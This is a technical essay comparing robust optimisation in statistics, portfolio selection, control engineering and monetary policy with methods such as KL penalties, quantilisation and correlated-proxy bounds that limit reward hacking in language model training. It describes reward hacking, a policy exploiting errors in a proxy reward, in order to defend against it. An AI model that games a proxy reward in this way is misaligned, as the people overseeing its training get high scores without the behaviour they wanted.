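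The chi-squared formula shows why. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so the worst case moves weight onto its mistakes. If the ordinary error rate is $e$, the worst-case rate is $e+\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}$, up to a maximum of 1. At a radius of 0.04, an error rate of 5% becomes 9.4% and one of 10% becomes 16%. The worst-case rate rises with the ordinary rate until it reaches 1, so the classifier with the fewest errors is best by either measure. Hu and colleagues showed that the problem can also occur with the smoother losses used in training. Similarly, if a policy's answer to each prompt either passes or fails a test, a worst case over reweighted prompts ranks policies by their ordinary pass rate.

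To fix this, they divided the data into groups and narrowed the set to distributions that change the size of each group but not the relative weights of the examples within it. Two classifiers with the same overall error rate can then differ in the worst case, because one may concentrate its errors in a single group.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2020) reports a further obstacle. One task was to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people in the training data were men, and an ordinary network classified only about 41% of blond men correctly in the test, although its overall accuracy was about 95%. Minimising the loss of the worst group hardly helped, because a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so every group already had a training loss near zero.

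The worst-group objective worked when combined with much stronger regularisation, either a penalty on large weights or stopping training early, which kept the network from memorising the examples. With a strong penalty, accuracy on the worst group rose to about 87%, while overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The penalty without the worst-group objective did not help. In 2022 Runtian Zhai and colleagues proved that, for linear models and very wide networks, reweighting leads to essentially the same model as ordinary training unless the regularisation is strong enough to raise the training loss noticeably.

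Group methods need someone to label the groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reduced this requirement by training a network in the ordinary way and then refitting only its last layer on a small dataset in which all groups were equally common. This roughly matched worst-group training on standard image tasks, which suggests that the ordinary network had already learned the relevant features but gave them too little weight.

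Outliers cause a different failure. A mislabelled example has a high loss when the model predicts the correct label, so a worst-case method gives it extra weight. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong and the method trains on the tenth of examples with the highest loss. If all the wrong labels fall in that tenth, they make up 20% of the examples it trains on. *DORO* (Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that performance varied sharply during training, and that removing suspected outliers made it steadier. Its method discards a small fraction of the highest-loss examples and applies the worst case to the rest.

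This remedy partly does the opposite of distributionally robust optimisation. Kuhn and colleagues note that many of the estimators statisticians use against outliers come from optimising for the *best* distribution in an ambiguity set. Such an estimator gives less weight to cases that fit badly because they are probably errors, while a worst-case method gives them more weight because they may come from a neglected group. The loss alone isn't enough to tell which they are. If 2% of annotators disagree with the rest about an answer, they may have misread it, or they may be the only ones who noticed what was wrong with it. The designer needs other evidence, such as a second opinion on the same comparisons, before deciding whether to discard their votes or give them more weight.

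## Lessons from portfolio selection and control engineering

Investors and control engineers were optimising against estimated models decades before anyone trained a reward model. In both fields, solutions that were optimal under the model sometimes failed badly in use, and researchers turned to worst-case design. The results depended heavily on which errors the designs guarded against.

### Portfolios that magnify errors

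In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed that investors should trade off the average return of a portfolio against its variance. Let $w$ be the share of wealth in each asset, $\mu$ the expected returns above the risk-free rate, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of returns. The investor maximises

$$w^\top\mu-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,w^\top\Sigma w$$

where $\gamma$ is the investor's aversion to risk. The solution is $w=\Sigma^{-1}\mu/\gamma$. Investors don't know $\mu$ or $\Sigma$, so they estimate both from past returns.

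Michaud (1989) argues in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the main problem with this method is its tendency to maximise the effects of errors in the estimates. The result can be worse than dividing the money equally. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) give an extreme example in *1/N*. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of wealth in the first asset and −535% in the second, which the investor must borrow and sell. The investor expects a return of 14.4% but on average gets 8%, with a standard deviation of 26%.

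Because the two assets are nearly identical, a bet on one against the other has a standard deviation of only 2.8%, so an extra point of return looks almost free of risk. With ten years of data, the standard error of the estimated difference in their returns is 0.9 points, so an error of one point would not be unusual.

In 2006 Mark Kritzman called the charge of "error maximization" hype, arguing that holding the wrong asset makes little difference when assets are close substitutes. This is true in the example if the investor cannot sell borrowed assets, because the investor then puts everything in the first asset and the return is still 8% with a standard deviation of 20%. Michaud replied that even in Kritzman's own examples, the optimised portfolios did worse on average than equal weighting when tested on new data. A language model's policy can't assign negative probabilities, so it can't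 take positions like −535%. It loses most when the response with the highest score is much worse than the alternatives.

### Robust portfolios

Donald Goldfarb and Garud Iyengar applied robust optimisation to portfolio selection in *Robust portfolio selection problems* (2003). They assumed that a few common factors, such as the overall market, drive most returns, and estimated each asset's sensitivity to these factors by regression. They used the regression's confidence regions as the uncertainty sets and reformulated the worst-case problem as a conic programme.

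A simpler version treats only the expected returns as uncertain. With $T$ years of data and an ellipsoid of radius $\kappa$, the worst-case return of a portfolio is

$$w^\top\hat\mu-\kappa\sqrt{\frac{w^\top\Sigma w}{T}}$$

Suppose the investor who would have held 635% and −535% uses this formula with ten years of data and $\kappa=2$. The holdings shrink to 294% and −194%, still far from half and half. The worst case lowers the two assets' estimated returns by similar amounts, 12.2 and 11.6 points, because assets that move together are likely to have similar estimation errors. Most of the protection is therefore against an error that both assets share, which has little effect on the choice between them.

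Ceria and Stubbs (2006), in *Incorporating estimation errors into portfolio selection*, objected that standard robust optimisation assumes every error hurts the investor. They assumed instead that favourable errors are as common as unfavourable ones. In the two-asset example, we can represent this by requiring the two errors to sum to zero. With the same radius, the worst case then lowers the first asset's return by 0.9 points and raises the second's by 0.9. This more than reverses the estimated difference, so the investor holds half of each. Ceria and Stubbs report that, in computational experiments, their portfolios typically outperformed ordinary mean-variance portfolios and were usually less sensitive to the inputs.

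Both calculations use the same radius and data. Caution helped much more when it was applied to the difference between the assets, because error in that difference distorted the choice.

### Fourteen models against equal weighting

A robust portfolio can beat an ordinary optimised one and still not consistently beat equal weighting. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 models with a rule that puts $1/N$ of the money in each of $N$ assets. Across seven datasets, none of the models was consistently better than this rule on trading volume or on either of two measures of risk-adjusted return.

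One of the measures was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation. In the 2006 version, DeMiguel and colleagues estimated each model from the previous 120 months, recorded its return in the next month, and moved the window forward a month. They also calculated the Sharpe ratio an investor with hindsight would have had by fitting the mean-variance portfolio to the whole period.

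| Monthly Sharpe ratio | Mean-variance, with hindsight | Mean-variance, new data | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US portfolios with four factors | 0.54 | −0.00 | 0.18 |

On the data used to choose the weights, optimisation looks two or three times as good as equal weighting in two of these three datasets, but on new data it does worse in all three.

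DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data optimisation needs. Let $S_*$ be the Sharpe ratio of the truly optimal portfolio and $S_e$ that of equal weighting. If the investor knew the true returns, optimising would raise the objective by $(S_*^2-S_e^2)/2\gamma$. If the investor knows the covariances but estimates the returns from $M$ months of data, the errors lower it by $N/(2\gamma M)$ on average. Equal weighting is therefore better as long as

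$$S_*^2-S_e^2<\frac{N}{M}$$

For example, with 25 assets and monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.20 and 0.15, the investor needs 1,429 months (119 years) of data. When the covariances are also unknown, DeMiguel and colleagues estimate that the investor needs about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50, based on the US stock market. Investors usually use 60 or 120 months of data.

The comparison is weaker evidence against robust portfolios than against ordinary ones. DeMiguel and colleagues considered a maximin portfolio, but the 2006 version of their paper did not report its results separately. They reasoned that, as a mixture of the mean-variance and minimum-variance portfolios, it must perform somewhere between the two. But a mixture can outperform both of its parts if their losses partly offset each other. In 2011, Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou similarly mixed optimised portfolios with equal weighting,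 and the mixtures often beat equal weighting alone.

One of the models that did comparatively well minimised variance, ignored estimated returns and banned short selling. Returns are harder to estimate than covariances, so this model discards the least reliable inputs. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to equal weighting is the reference policy, since it does not use the proxy reward. The portfolio results suggest comparing any robust policy with the reference policy as well as with a policy that maximises the proxy.

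### Shrinkage with a harder parameter

Scherer (2007), in *Can robust portfolio optimisation help to build better portfolios?*, argued that robust portfolios amount to Bayesian shrinkage, with a parameter that is harder to set. The formula for the worst-case return shows why. If $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the chosen portfolio, the investor behaves as though risk aversion had risen from $\gamma$ to

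$$\gamma+\frac{\kappa}{\sigma_p\sqrt T}$$

In the two-asset example, this raises risk aversion from 2.1 to 5.1. An investor who kept a risk aversion of 2.1 but shrank the estimated difference in returns from 1 point to 0.42 would choose the same portfolio. Under the shrinkage formula, that much shrinkage corresponds to a prior belief that the true difference is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. It is much easier for an investor to judge whether that standard deviation is plausible for two such similar assets than to judge whether a radius of 2 is.

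The implied belief also depends on factors unrelated to the evidence, such as risk aversion. With the same data and radius, an investor with a risk aversion of 5 would shrink the difference to 0.62 points instead of 0.42. Risk aversion should affect what an investor buys, but not what they expect the assets to earn.

In *Robust Bayesian allocation*, Meucci derives the uncertainty set from the posterior distribution, so the set adjusts to the data and any prior knowledge. As the investor becomes more averse to estimation risk, the resulting portfolio moves towards the minimum-variance portfolio. Deriving the set from the posterior makes it easier to interpret, but the investor still has to choose the degree of aversion.

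Scherer's equivalence also depends on the shape of the set. When the errors have to cancel, the investor in the example holds exactly half of each asset whenever the estimated difference is below 1.8 points, or two standard errors. Shrinking the estimate by a fixed fraction would give exactly half only if the estimated difference were zero. A designer who uses an ordinary ellipsoid and has a credible prior could reasonably use the prior directly. Robust optimisation is more useful when the designer can say which errors are possible but can't assign them probabilities.

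### Optimal controllers without a margin

Control engineers design systems that correct themselves, such as autopilots. In the 1960s they developed the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* controller, which is optimal for a linear system with normally distributed noise. It minimises the average of squared deviations plus squared control effort. A filter estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and a regulator multiplies the estimate by fixed numbers, called gains, to calculate the correction.

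If the controller can measure the state exactly, the optimal regulator has a guaranteed safety margin. The system remains stable if the actuator, which applies the control force, is any amount stronger than the model assumes, or as little as half as strong. In 1978 John Doyle showed with a counterexample that there is no guaranteed margin when the controller has to estimate the state.

His system has two state variables, a control $u$, a disturbance $\xi$ and a measurement $y$ with noise $\varepsilon$:

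$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+\xi,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u+\xi,\qquad y=x_1+\varepsilon$$

Let $q$ be the penalty on the squared value of $x_1+x_2$, relative to a penalty of 1 on squared effort, and let $\nu$ be the strength of the disturbance relative to the measurement noise. The optimal regulator has gains of $f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$, and the optimal filter has gains of $d=2+\sqrt{4+\nu}$. Now suppose that the actuator is $m$ times as strong as the model assumes. Doyle calculated the characteristic polynomial, whose coefficients must all be positive for the system to be stable. Its constant term is $1+(1-m)df$, so stability requires

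$$m<1+\frac{1}{df}$$

With $q=\nu=60$, both gains are 10, and the system becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1% too strong. With $q=\nu=9{,}996$, both gains are 102, and an actuator 0.01% too strong is enough to make the system unstable. Demanding tighter control or assuming stronger disturbances can make the margin arbitrarily small. Doyle noted that engineers had often regarded both choices as ways to make a design less sensitive.

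The controller accounts for random disturbances by minimising average cost over them, but it treats the model of the system as exact. Averaging over disturbances does not protect against errors in the model.

Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise, giving up some optimality for a better margin. Whether the margin improves depends on where the designer assumes the noise enters. In his example, assuming a stronger disturbance $\xi$, which affects both variables equally, makes the margin smaller. If the designer instead assumes very strong actuator noise, with an intensity of a million, the system with $q=60$ stays stable until the actuator is about three times too strong. This assumption helps because it guards against error in the actuator's strength, which is the error that makes the system unstable.

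### H-infinity design and Bode's integral

George Zames began a more systematic approach in 1981, known as *H-infinity control*. Its designers minimise the largest amplification at any frequency instead of an average cost. They can also describe model error as a set. Suppose that the true system's response may differ from the model's by a fraction $\delta$ at every frequency, without any change in the number of unstable modes. Let $T(i\omega)$ be the response of the controlled system to a command at frequency $\omega$. The system is stable for every error in the set if

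$$|T(i\omega)|<\frac1\delta\qquad\text{at every frequency } \omega$$

If the peak of $|T|$ is 2, the design tolerates any relative error below 50%. In Doyle's example with a 1% margin, the peak must be at least 100. Designers normally let $\delta$ vary with frequency, because models tend to be less accurate for fast movements than for slow ones. Designing for the worst case within these error bounds is maximin over a set of systems.

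There is also a limit to what any controller can do, which Hendrik Bode published in 1945. Let $|S(i\omega)|$ be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at frequency $\omega$. If the system is stable without feedback and responds weakly enough to high frequencies, then

$$\int_0^\infty \log|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega=0$$

Feedback reduces the disturbance where $|S|$ is below 1 and amplifies it where $|S|$ is above 1. The integral implies that reducing the disturbance at some frequencies requires amplifying it at others.

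Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth at frequencies from 0 to 1, which contributes $-2.3$ to the integral. Spreading the amplification evenly over frequencies from 1 to 10 makes disturbances there 29% larger. If the hardware restricts the amplification to frequencies from 1 to 2, disturbances there become ten times as large. An unstable system is harder to control because its integral must equal $\pi$ times the sum of its unstable growth rates, instead of zero. Doyle's system has two growth rates of 1, so its integral must equal $2\pi$. The same reduction, with the amplification spread evenly from 1 to 10, would make disturbances in that range about 2.6 times as large.

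Making a controller more robust to slow disturbances therefore makes it more sensitive to faster ones. This is worthwhile if the faster ones are rare, but not if the designer just forgot about them. Bode's integral is a theorem about linear feedback, so it doesn't prove that a robust policy must get worse somewhere, but the minimax estimate of a proportion involved a similar trade-off.

### Robust monetary policy

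Economists borrowed these methods because central banks also have to act on models they don't fully trust. In Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, policymakers and private agents treat their models as approximations. A one-period version of the resulting problem is

$$\max_x\ \min_Q\ \Big\{\mathbb E_Q[R(x,Z)]+\theta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}$$

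where $P$ is the approximating model. An imaginary opponent picks a worse distribution $Q$ but must pay $\theta$ for each unit of KL divergence. A large $\theta$ expresses confidence in the model. The minimum equals $-\theta\log\mathbb E_P[e^{-R/\theta}]$, the formula for a KL ambiguity set with a fixed penalty in place of the radius.

Few people have an opinion about the right value of $\theta$, so Hansen and Sargent ask how easily the available data could distinguish the approximating model from the worst-case one. Given a sample, a likelihood test picks whichever model makes it more likely. Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* defines the *detection-error probability* as the average of the test's two error rates, one for samples from each model. It is 50% if the models are indistinguishable and near zero if they are easy to tell apart.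 In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent (2010) propose using this probability to keep the amount of robustness empirically plausible.

Suppose that quarterly growth is normal and independent, with a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.5$ points, and that the payoff is growth itself. The worst-case model lowers the mean by $\sigma^2/\theta$. With $n$ quarters of data, the detection-error probability is

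$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sigma\sqrt n}{2\theta}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\theta=2.5$, the mean falls to 0.4%. Fifty years of data would give a detection-error probability of 7.9%, so a statistician would still sometimes confuse annual growth of 2% with 1.6%. Over another fifty years, that difference would leave the economy about 18% smaller. If the economist insists on a probability of at least 10%, $\theta$ has to be at least 2.76.

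This method responds to data, which strict maximin often fails to do. With 200 years of data, the detection-error probability at $\theta=2.5$ would be only 0.2%, so the economist would choose a larger $\theta$ and worry less about model error. But the method can't limit worry about errors that the data could never reveal. If two reward functions agree on every response that people have judged, the comparisons can't distinguish them, and the detection-error probability is 50% however much they differ on other responses.

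### Sims's objections

Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, accepted that worst-case rules can describe how people behave. But he saw no reason to recommend them to a central bank, because they violate the sure-thing principle and can lead people to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* gives a later example of worst-case rules describing behaviour, in which modest doubts about a model explain asset prices that would otherwise imply very high risk aversion.

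Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7. They hold one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. If they value each ticket separately by its worst case, each is worth 30 cents, so they would sell both for 31 cents each and give up a certain dollar for 62 cents. Someone who values the two tickets together avoids this mistake, and so does a designer who evaluates a whole policy at once.

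Sims's other main objection was that economists were guarding against the wrong uncertainties. Existing studies of robust monetary policy concentrated on coefficients in linear approximations to a model. He thought it was probably much more important to consider whether inflation has any long-run effect on output, and whether the economy could fall into a deflationary spiral, with interest rates near zero and the central bank unable to control prices. All three applied studies he discussed left out the lower limit on interest rates.

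He also showed how a convenient way of writing a model can hide much of the uncertainty. Suppose a policymaker wants $ax$ to be close to a target $y$, where $x$ is the policy and its effect $a$ has mean $\bar a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$. The policy that minimises the average squared error is

$$x=\frac{\bar a}{\bar a^2+\sigma_a^2}\,y$$

With $\bar a=1$ and $\sigma_a^2=0.25$, the policymaker should choose $x=0.8y$, or 8.8 for a target of 11. Suppose the target is usually 10, and an economist writes the model in terms of deviations from that level. If the economist treats $a$ as uncertain only for the deviations, the recommended policy is $10+0.8\times1=10.8$. The economist has applied caution to a tenth or less of the policy and treated the rest as certain. A designer could make the same mistake by guarding against small errors in a proxy reward while assuming the proxy measures roughly the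 right thing.

Some economists preferred worst-case methods because they seemed easier to compute than probabilities over models. Sims doubted this, pointing out that Glenn Rudebusch had already used probabilities with models of similar size. He still thought worst-case calculations could help find priors worth considering. A policymaker can discard the least favourable prior if it is absurd, but learns something if it seems plausible and leads to a very different decision.

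In December 2008 the Federal Reserve cut its target interest rate to between 0 and 0.25% and kept it there for seven years. If a policy was designed to be robust to errors in a model's coefficients, but the model had no lower limit on interest rates, the policy offered no protection against that limit.

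## Optimising a policy against the worst reward consistent with the proxy

Training a language model with a KL penalty is a form of robust optimisation, because maximising the proxy reward minus the penalty is equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward over a particular set of reward functions. The reward functions in that set show which errors the penalty guards against.

### The opponent inside the KL penalty

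Consider a single prompt, and let $\Delta(y)$ be the amount by which the proxy overrates response $y$, so that the true reward is $\hat r(y)-\Delta(y)$. The *Donsker–Varadhan formula* writes the KL divergence as a maximum over all such errors:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\max_{\Delta}\Big\{\tfrac1\tau\,\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta]-\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\tau}\big]\Big\}$$

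This follows from the identity behind the worst case in a KL ambiguity set. With $-\Delta$ in place of the reward, it implies that the expression in braces is at most the divergence, with equality when $\Delta=\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

Adding a constant to every error leaves the expression unchanged, so we can choose the constant that makes the logarithm zero. Multiplying by $\tau$ and subtracting from the average proxy reward then gives

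$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\min_{\Delta:\ \mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\tau}]\le1}\ \mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-\Delta]$$

The left-hand side is what developers maximise. The right-hand side is the policy's lowest average reward over an uncertainty set.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that adding any convex penalty on the policy is equivalent to optimising against a worst-case reward. They also proved that the policy that maximises the penalised objective is optimal for that worst-case reward without the penalty. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) goes in the opposite direction and derives the penalty from an uncertainty set. This penalty is the largest average error that the set allows for the policy, which is the safety margin from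 robust linear programming.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the set for the KL penalty and gives an example with two actions whose proxy rewards are 1.1 and 0.8. If the reference policy takes each action half the time and $\tau=1$, the best policy takes the better action 57% of the time. In the worst case, the proxy reward is 0.14 too high for that action and 0.16 too low for the other, so both are worth 0.96. Shifting probability between them would then not raise the expected reward, as with the mixed policy under the ellipsoid. At $\tau=0.1$ the set is smaller, and the best policy takes the better action 95% of the time.

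The constraint on $\Delta$ prevents the opponent from lowering every reward at once, so the proxy can overrate some responses only if it underrates others. But responses that the reference policy rarely gives have little weight in the constraint. With $\tau=1$, the proxy can overrate a one-in-a-million response by 10 if it underrates all the others by about 0.02. The KL penalty therefore accounts for large errors on unusual responses, where a reward model is likely to make them.

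However, the set depends only on $\tau$ and the reference policy. It is the same for a reward model trained on 600 comparisons as for one trained on 300,000, and it treats two equally rare responses alike even if people have judged many answers similar to one of them and none similar to the other. This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early.

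If the designer knows something about the errors, the formula also gives a bound for errors outside the set:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta]\ \le\ \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\tau\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\tau}\big]$$

This holds for every positive $\tau$. If the errors under the reference policy are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the last term is $s^2/(2\tau)$, and the best choice of $\tau$ gives a bound of $s\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. At a KL divergence of 8 nats, the policy's average error is at most four standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues proved a ceiling on gains that contains the same square root.

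The worst-case guarantee is a lower bound on the trained policy's true reward, and the policy can meet it while doing worse than the reference policy. In the two-action example, suppose the true rewards are 0.8 and 1.23, which the set allows. The trained policy then averages 0.98, which is above the guaranteed 0.96 but below the reference policy's 1.02. A designer who wants a guarantee that training does not lower the true reward needs a different set.

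### Capping the probability ratio

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more direct limit in 2016, known as *quantilisation*. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and keeps the top share $q$ of their total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its reference probability. Write $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the ratio of a response's new and old probabilities. A quantiliser's ratio is $1/q$ for the responses it keeps and zero for the rest, so any cost $k$ that is never negative satisfies

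$$\mathbb E_\pi[k]=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,k]\ \le\ \frac1q\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[k]$$

If the reference policy gives dangerous medical advice once in a million responses, a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ gives it at most once in ten thousand. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is, or whether responses with high proxy scores are more likely to cause it.

Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar limit. A response can be selected only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most $n$ times its reference probability. Best-of-100 therefore multiplies any such cost by at most 100, the same bound as for a quantiliser with $q=0.01$.

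This limit also corresponds to a worst case in which the designer knows only that an unmeasured cost averages at most $C$ under the reference policy, and the opponent puts all of that cost on the responses with the highest ratio of policy probability to reference probability. The policy's average cost is then $C$ times that ratio. Among all policies whose ratio never exceeds $1/q$, the quantiliser has the highest average proxy reward.

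As $q$ falls, the limit loosens much faster than the proxy score rises. If scores are normally distributed, the top 10% of responses average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.1% average 3.37. Moving from $q=0.1$ to $q=0.001$ therefore nearly doubles the gain in proxy reward but allows a hundred times as much harm. On tasks with several steps the limits multiply, so applying $q=0.1$ at three successive steps allows a thousandfold increase. The limit is a multiple of the harm that the reference policy already does, so the safety of quantilisation depends on how safe that policy is.

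The chi-squared divergence leads to a limit between these two. If the errors average zero under the reference policy and have standard deviation $s$, the same calculation as for the chi-squared ambiguity set gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta]=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(w-1)\Delta]\ \le\ s\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

| Limit on the policy | What the designer assumes about errors under the reference policy | Largest average error for the policy |
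|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | $\mathbb E[e^{\Delta/\tau}]\le1$ | $\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ |
| Chi-squared divergence | Mean zero, standard deviation at most $s$ | $s\sqrt{\chi^2}$ |
| Highest ratio | Never negative, mean at most $C$ | $C\max w$ |

The assumptions get weaker down the table. Bounding an average of exponentials restricts frequent large errors much more than bounding a variance does, and bounding the mean restricts them least. The weaker the assumption, the more tightly the designer has to control the policy's probability ratios.

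### The angle between two rewards

These limits depend on an assumption about the size of the proxy's errors. A designer may find it easier to judge how closely the proxy and the true reward agree overall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures this agreement as an angle.

Karwowski and colleagues studied tasks with many steps, where a policy has an *occupancy measure* $\eta$, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so every reward function is a direction in the space of occupancy measures. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a region with flat sides. They used this geometry to explain why the true reward can rise and then fall as a policy is optimised for the proxy.

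For example, suppose a policy does two things with frequencies $a$ and $b$, each at most 1. The proxy reward is $a+0.3b$ and the true reward is $a-0.3b$. Training starts at $a=b=0$ and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches $a=1$ and $b=0.3$, where the true reward is 0.91. After that, only $b$ can increase. As $b$ rises to 1, the proxy increases from 1.09 to 1.3, while the true reward falls to 0.7.

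Their stopping rule uses an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the two rewards. If training moves the policy from $A$ to $B$, some reward within that angle falls exactly when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\|\eta_B-\eta_A\|}<\sin\theta\,\|\hat r\|$$

where $\|\hat r\|$ is the length of the proxy reward as a vector, ignoring any part that cannot affect the ranking of policies. In the example, the angle is 33 degrees and the threshold is 0.57. The proxy rises by 1.04 per unit of distance at first and by 0.3 afterwards, so the rule stops training at the corner.

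Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on randomly generated pairs of rewards in small simulated environments, such as grids and random decision problems. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any permitted reward would fall, even if most would still rise. If the true reward in the example were $a+0.1b$, stopping at the corner would give up a gain from 1.03 to 1.1. The rule also needs a correct limit on the angle, because it can do as badly as ordinary training if the limit is too small.

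They also derived the best policy for the worst reward within the angle. It maximises

$$\|\eta_{\parallel}\|-\tan\theta\,\|\eta_{\perp}\|$$

where $\eta_{\parallel}$ is the part of the occupancy measure in the direction of the proxy and $\eta_{\perp}$ is the part at right angles to it. Their experiments covered only early stopping. A practical difficulty is that the angle counts errors equally in every situation, including situations that nobody has examined, so a designer can't easily estimate it from the behaviour of an existing policy.

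### Correlated proxies

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan addressed this difficulty in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They measure how well the proxy matches the true reward by the correlation $\rho$ between the two over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. A designer can estimate $\rho$ by having experts score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. They define *reward hacking* as the case where $\rho$ is positive but a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

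Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Their method, *occupancy-regularised policy optimisation* (ORPO), therefore subtracts a penalty for visiting different situations from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy, and $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the occupancy measures, rescaled to sum to one. Comparing occupancy measures matters because one unusual action can lead to a long stretch of unfamiliar situations. If a car takes a wrong turn and then drives normally, its actions look almost the same as before, but it is on a different road. On several benchmarks where policies exploit the proxy, penalising differences in occupancy measures led to a higher true reward than penalising differences in actions. The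 chi-squared version was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than the KL version and often led to a higher true reward.

The reason for this penalty takes one line of algebra. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let $m$ be the policy's average proxy reward on this scale. The proxy equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an unrelated part with variance 1. By the chi-squared bound, the unrelated part can contribute at most $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$ to $m$, so the true reward must account for the rest:

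$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{m-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}}{\rho}$$

### The worst reward with a given correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) replaces this bound with the exact worst case. Its uncertainty set contains every reward function that, under the reference policy, has correlation $\rho$ with the proxy and a fixed mean and variance. The paper shows that the choice of mean and variance doesn't affect which policy is best, so we can again use 0 and 1.

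They find the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers, but splitting the reward into parts leads to the same answer. With $\tilde r$ for the rescaled proxy, every reward in the set has the form

$$r=\rho\,\tilde r+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,u$$

where $u$ has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy. The opponent can choose only $u$.

Let $w$ now be the ratio of the two occupancy measures, $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$. Its departure from 1 also splits into two parts, $w-1=m\tilde r+g$. The term $m\tilde r$ is the part of the policy's change that follows the proxy. The remainder $g$ has no correlation with the proxy, and its variance is $\chi^2-m^2$. The policy's average of $u$ is $\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[g\,u]$, and the opponent makes this as low as possible by setting $u=-g/\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$. The worst-case reward is then

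$$r^*=\rho\,\tilde r-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\frac{w-1-m\tilde r}{\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}}$$

It is low for whatever the policy does more often than its proxy reward would explain. Averaging it over the policy's behaviour gives the closed-form objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \rho\,m-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})-m^2}$$

If the policy takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes, this value is a lower bound on the policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations.

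Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the policy's average proxy reward is 1.5 standard deviations above the reference policy's. If the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is 4, the guaranteed gain is $0.9-0.8\sqrt{4-2.25}$, or about −0.16, so the policy might be worse than the reference policy. A policy that reaches the same proxy reward with a divergence of 2.5 has a guaranteed gain of $0.9-0.8\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$. ORPO's bound gives −0.17 and 0.39 for these two policies.

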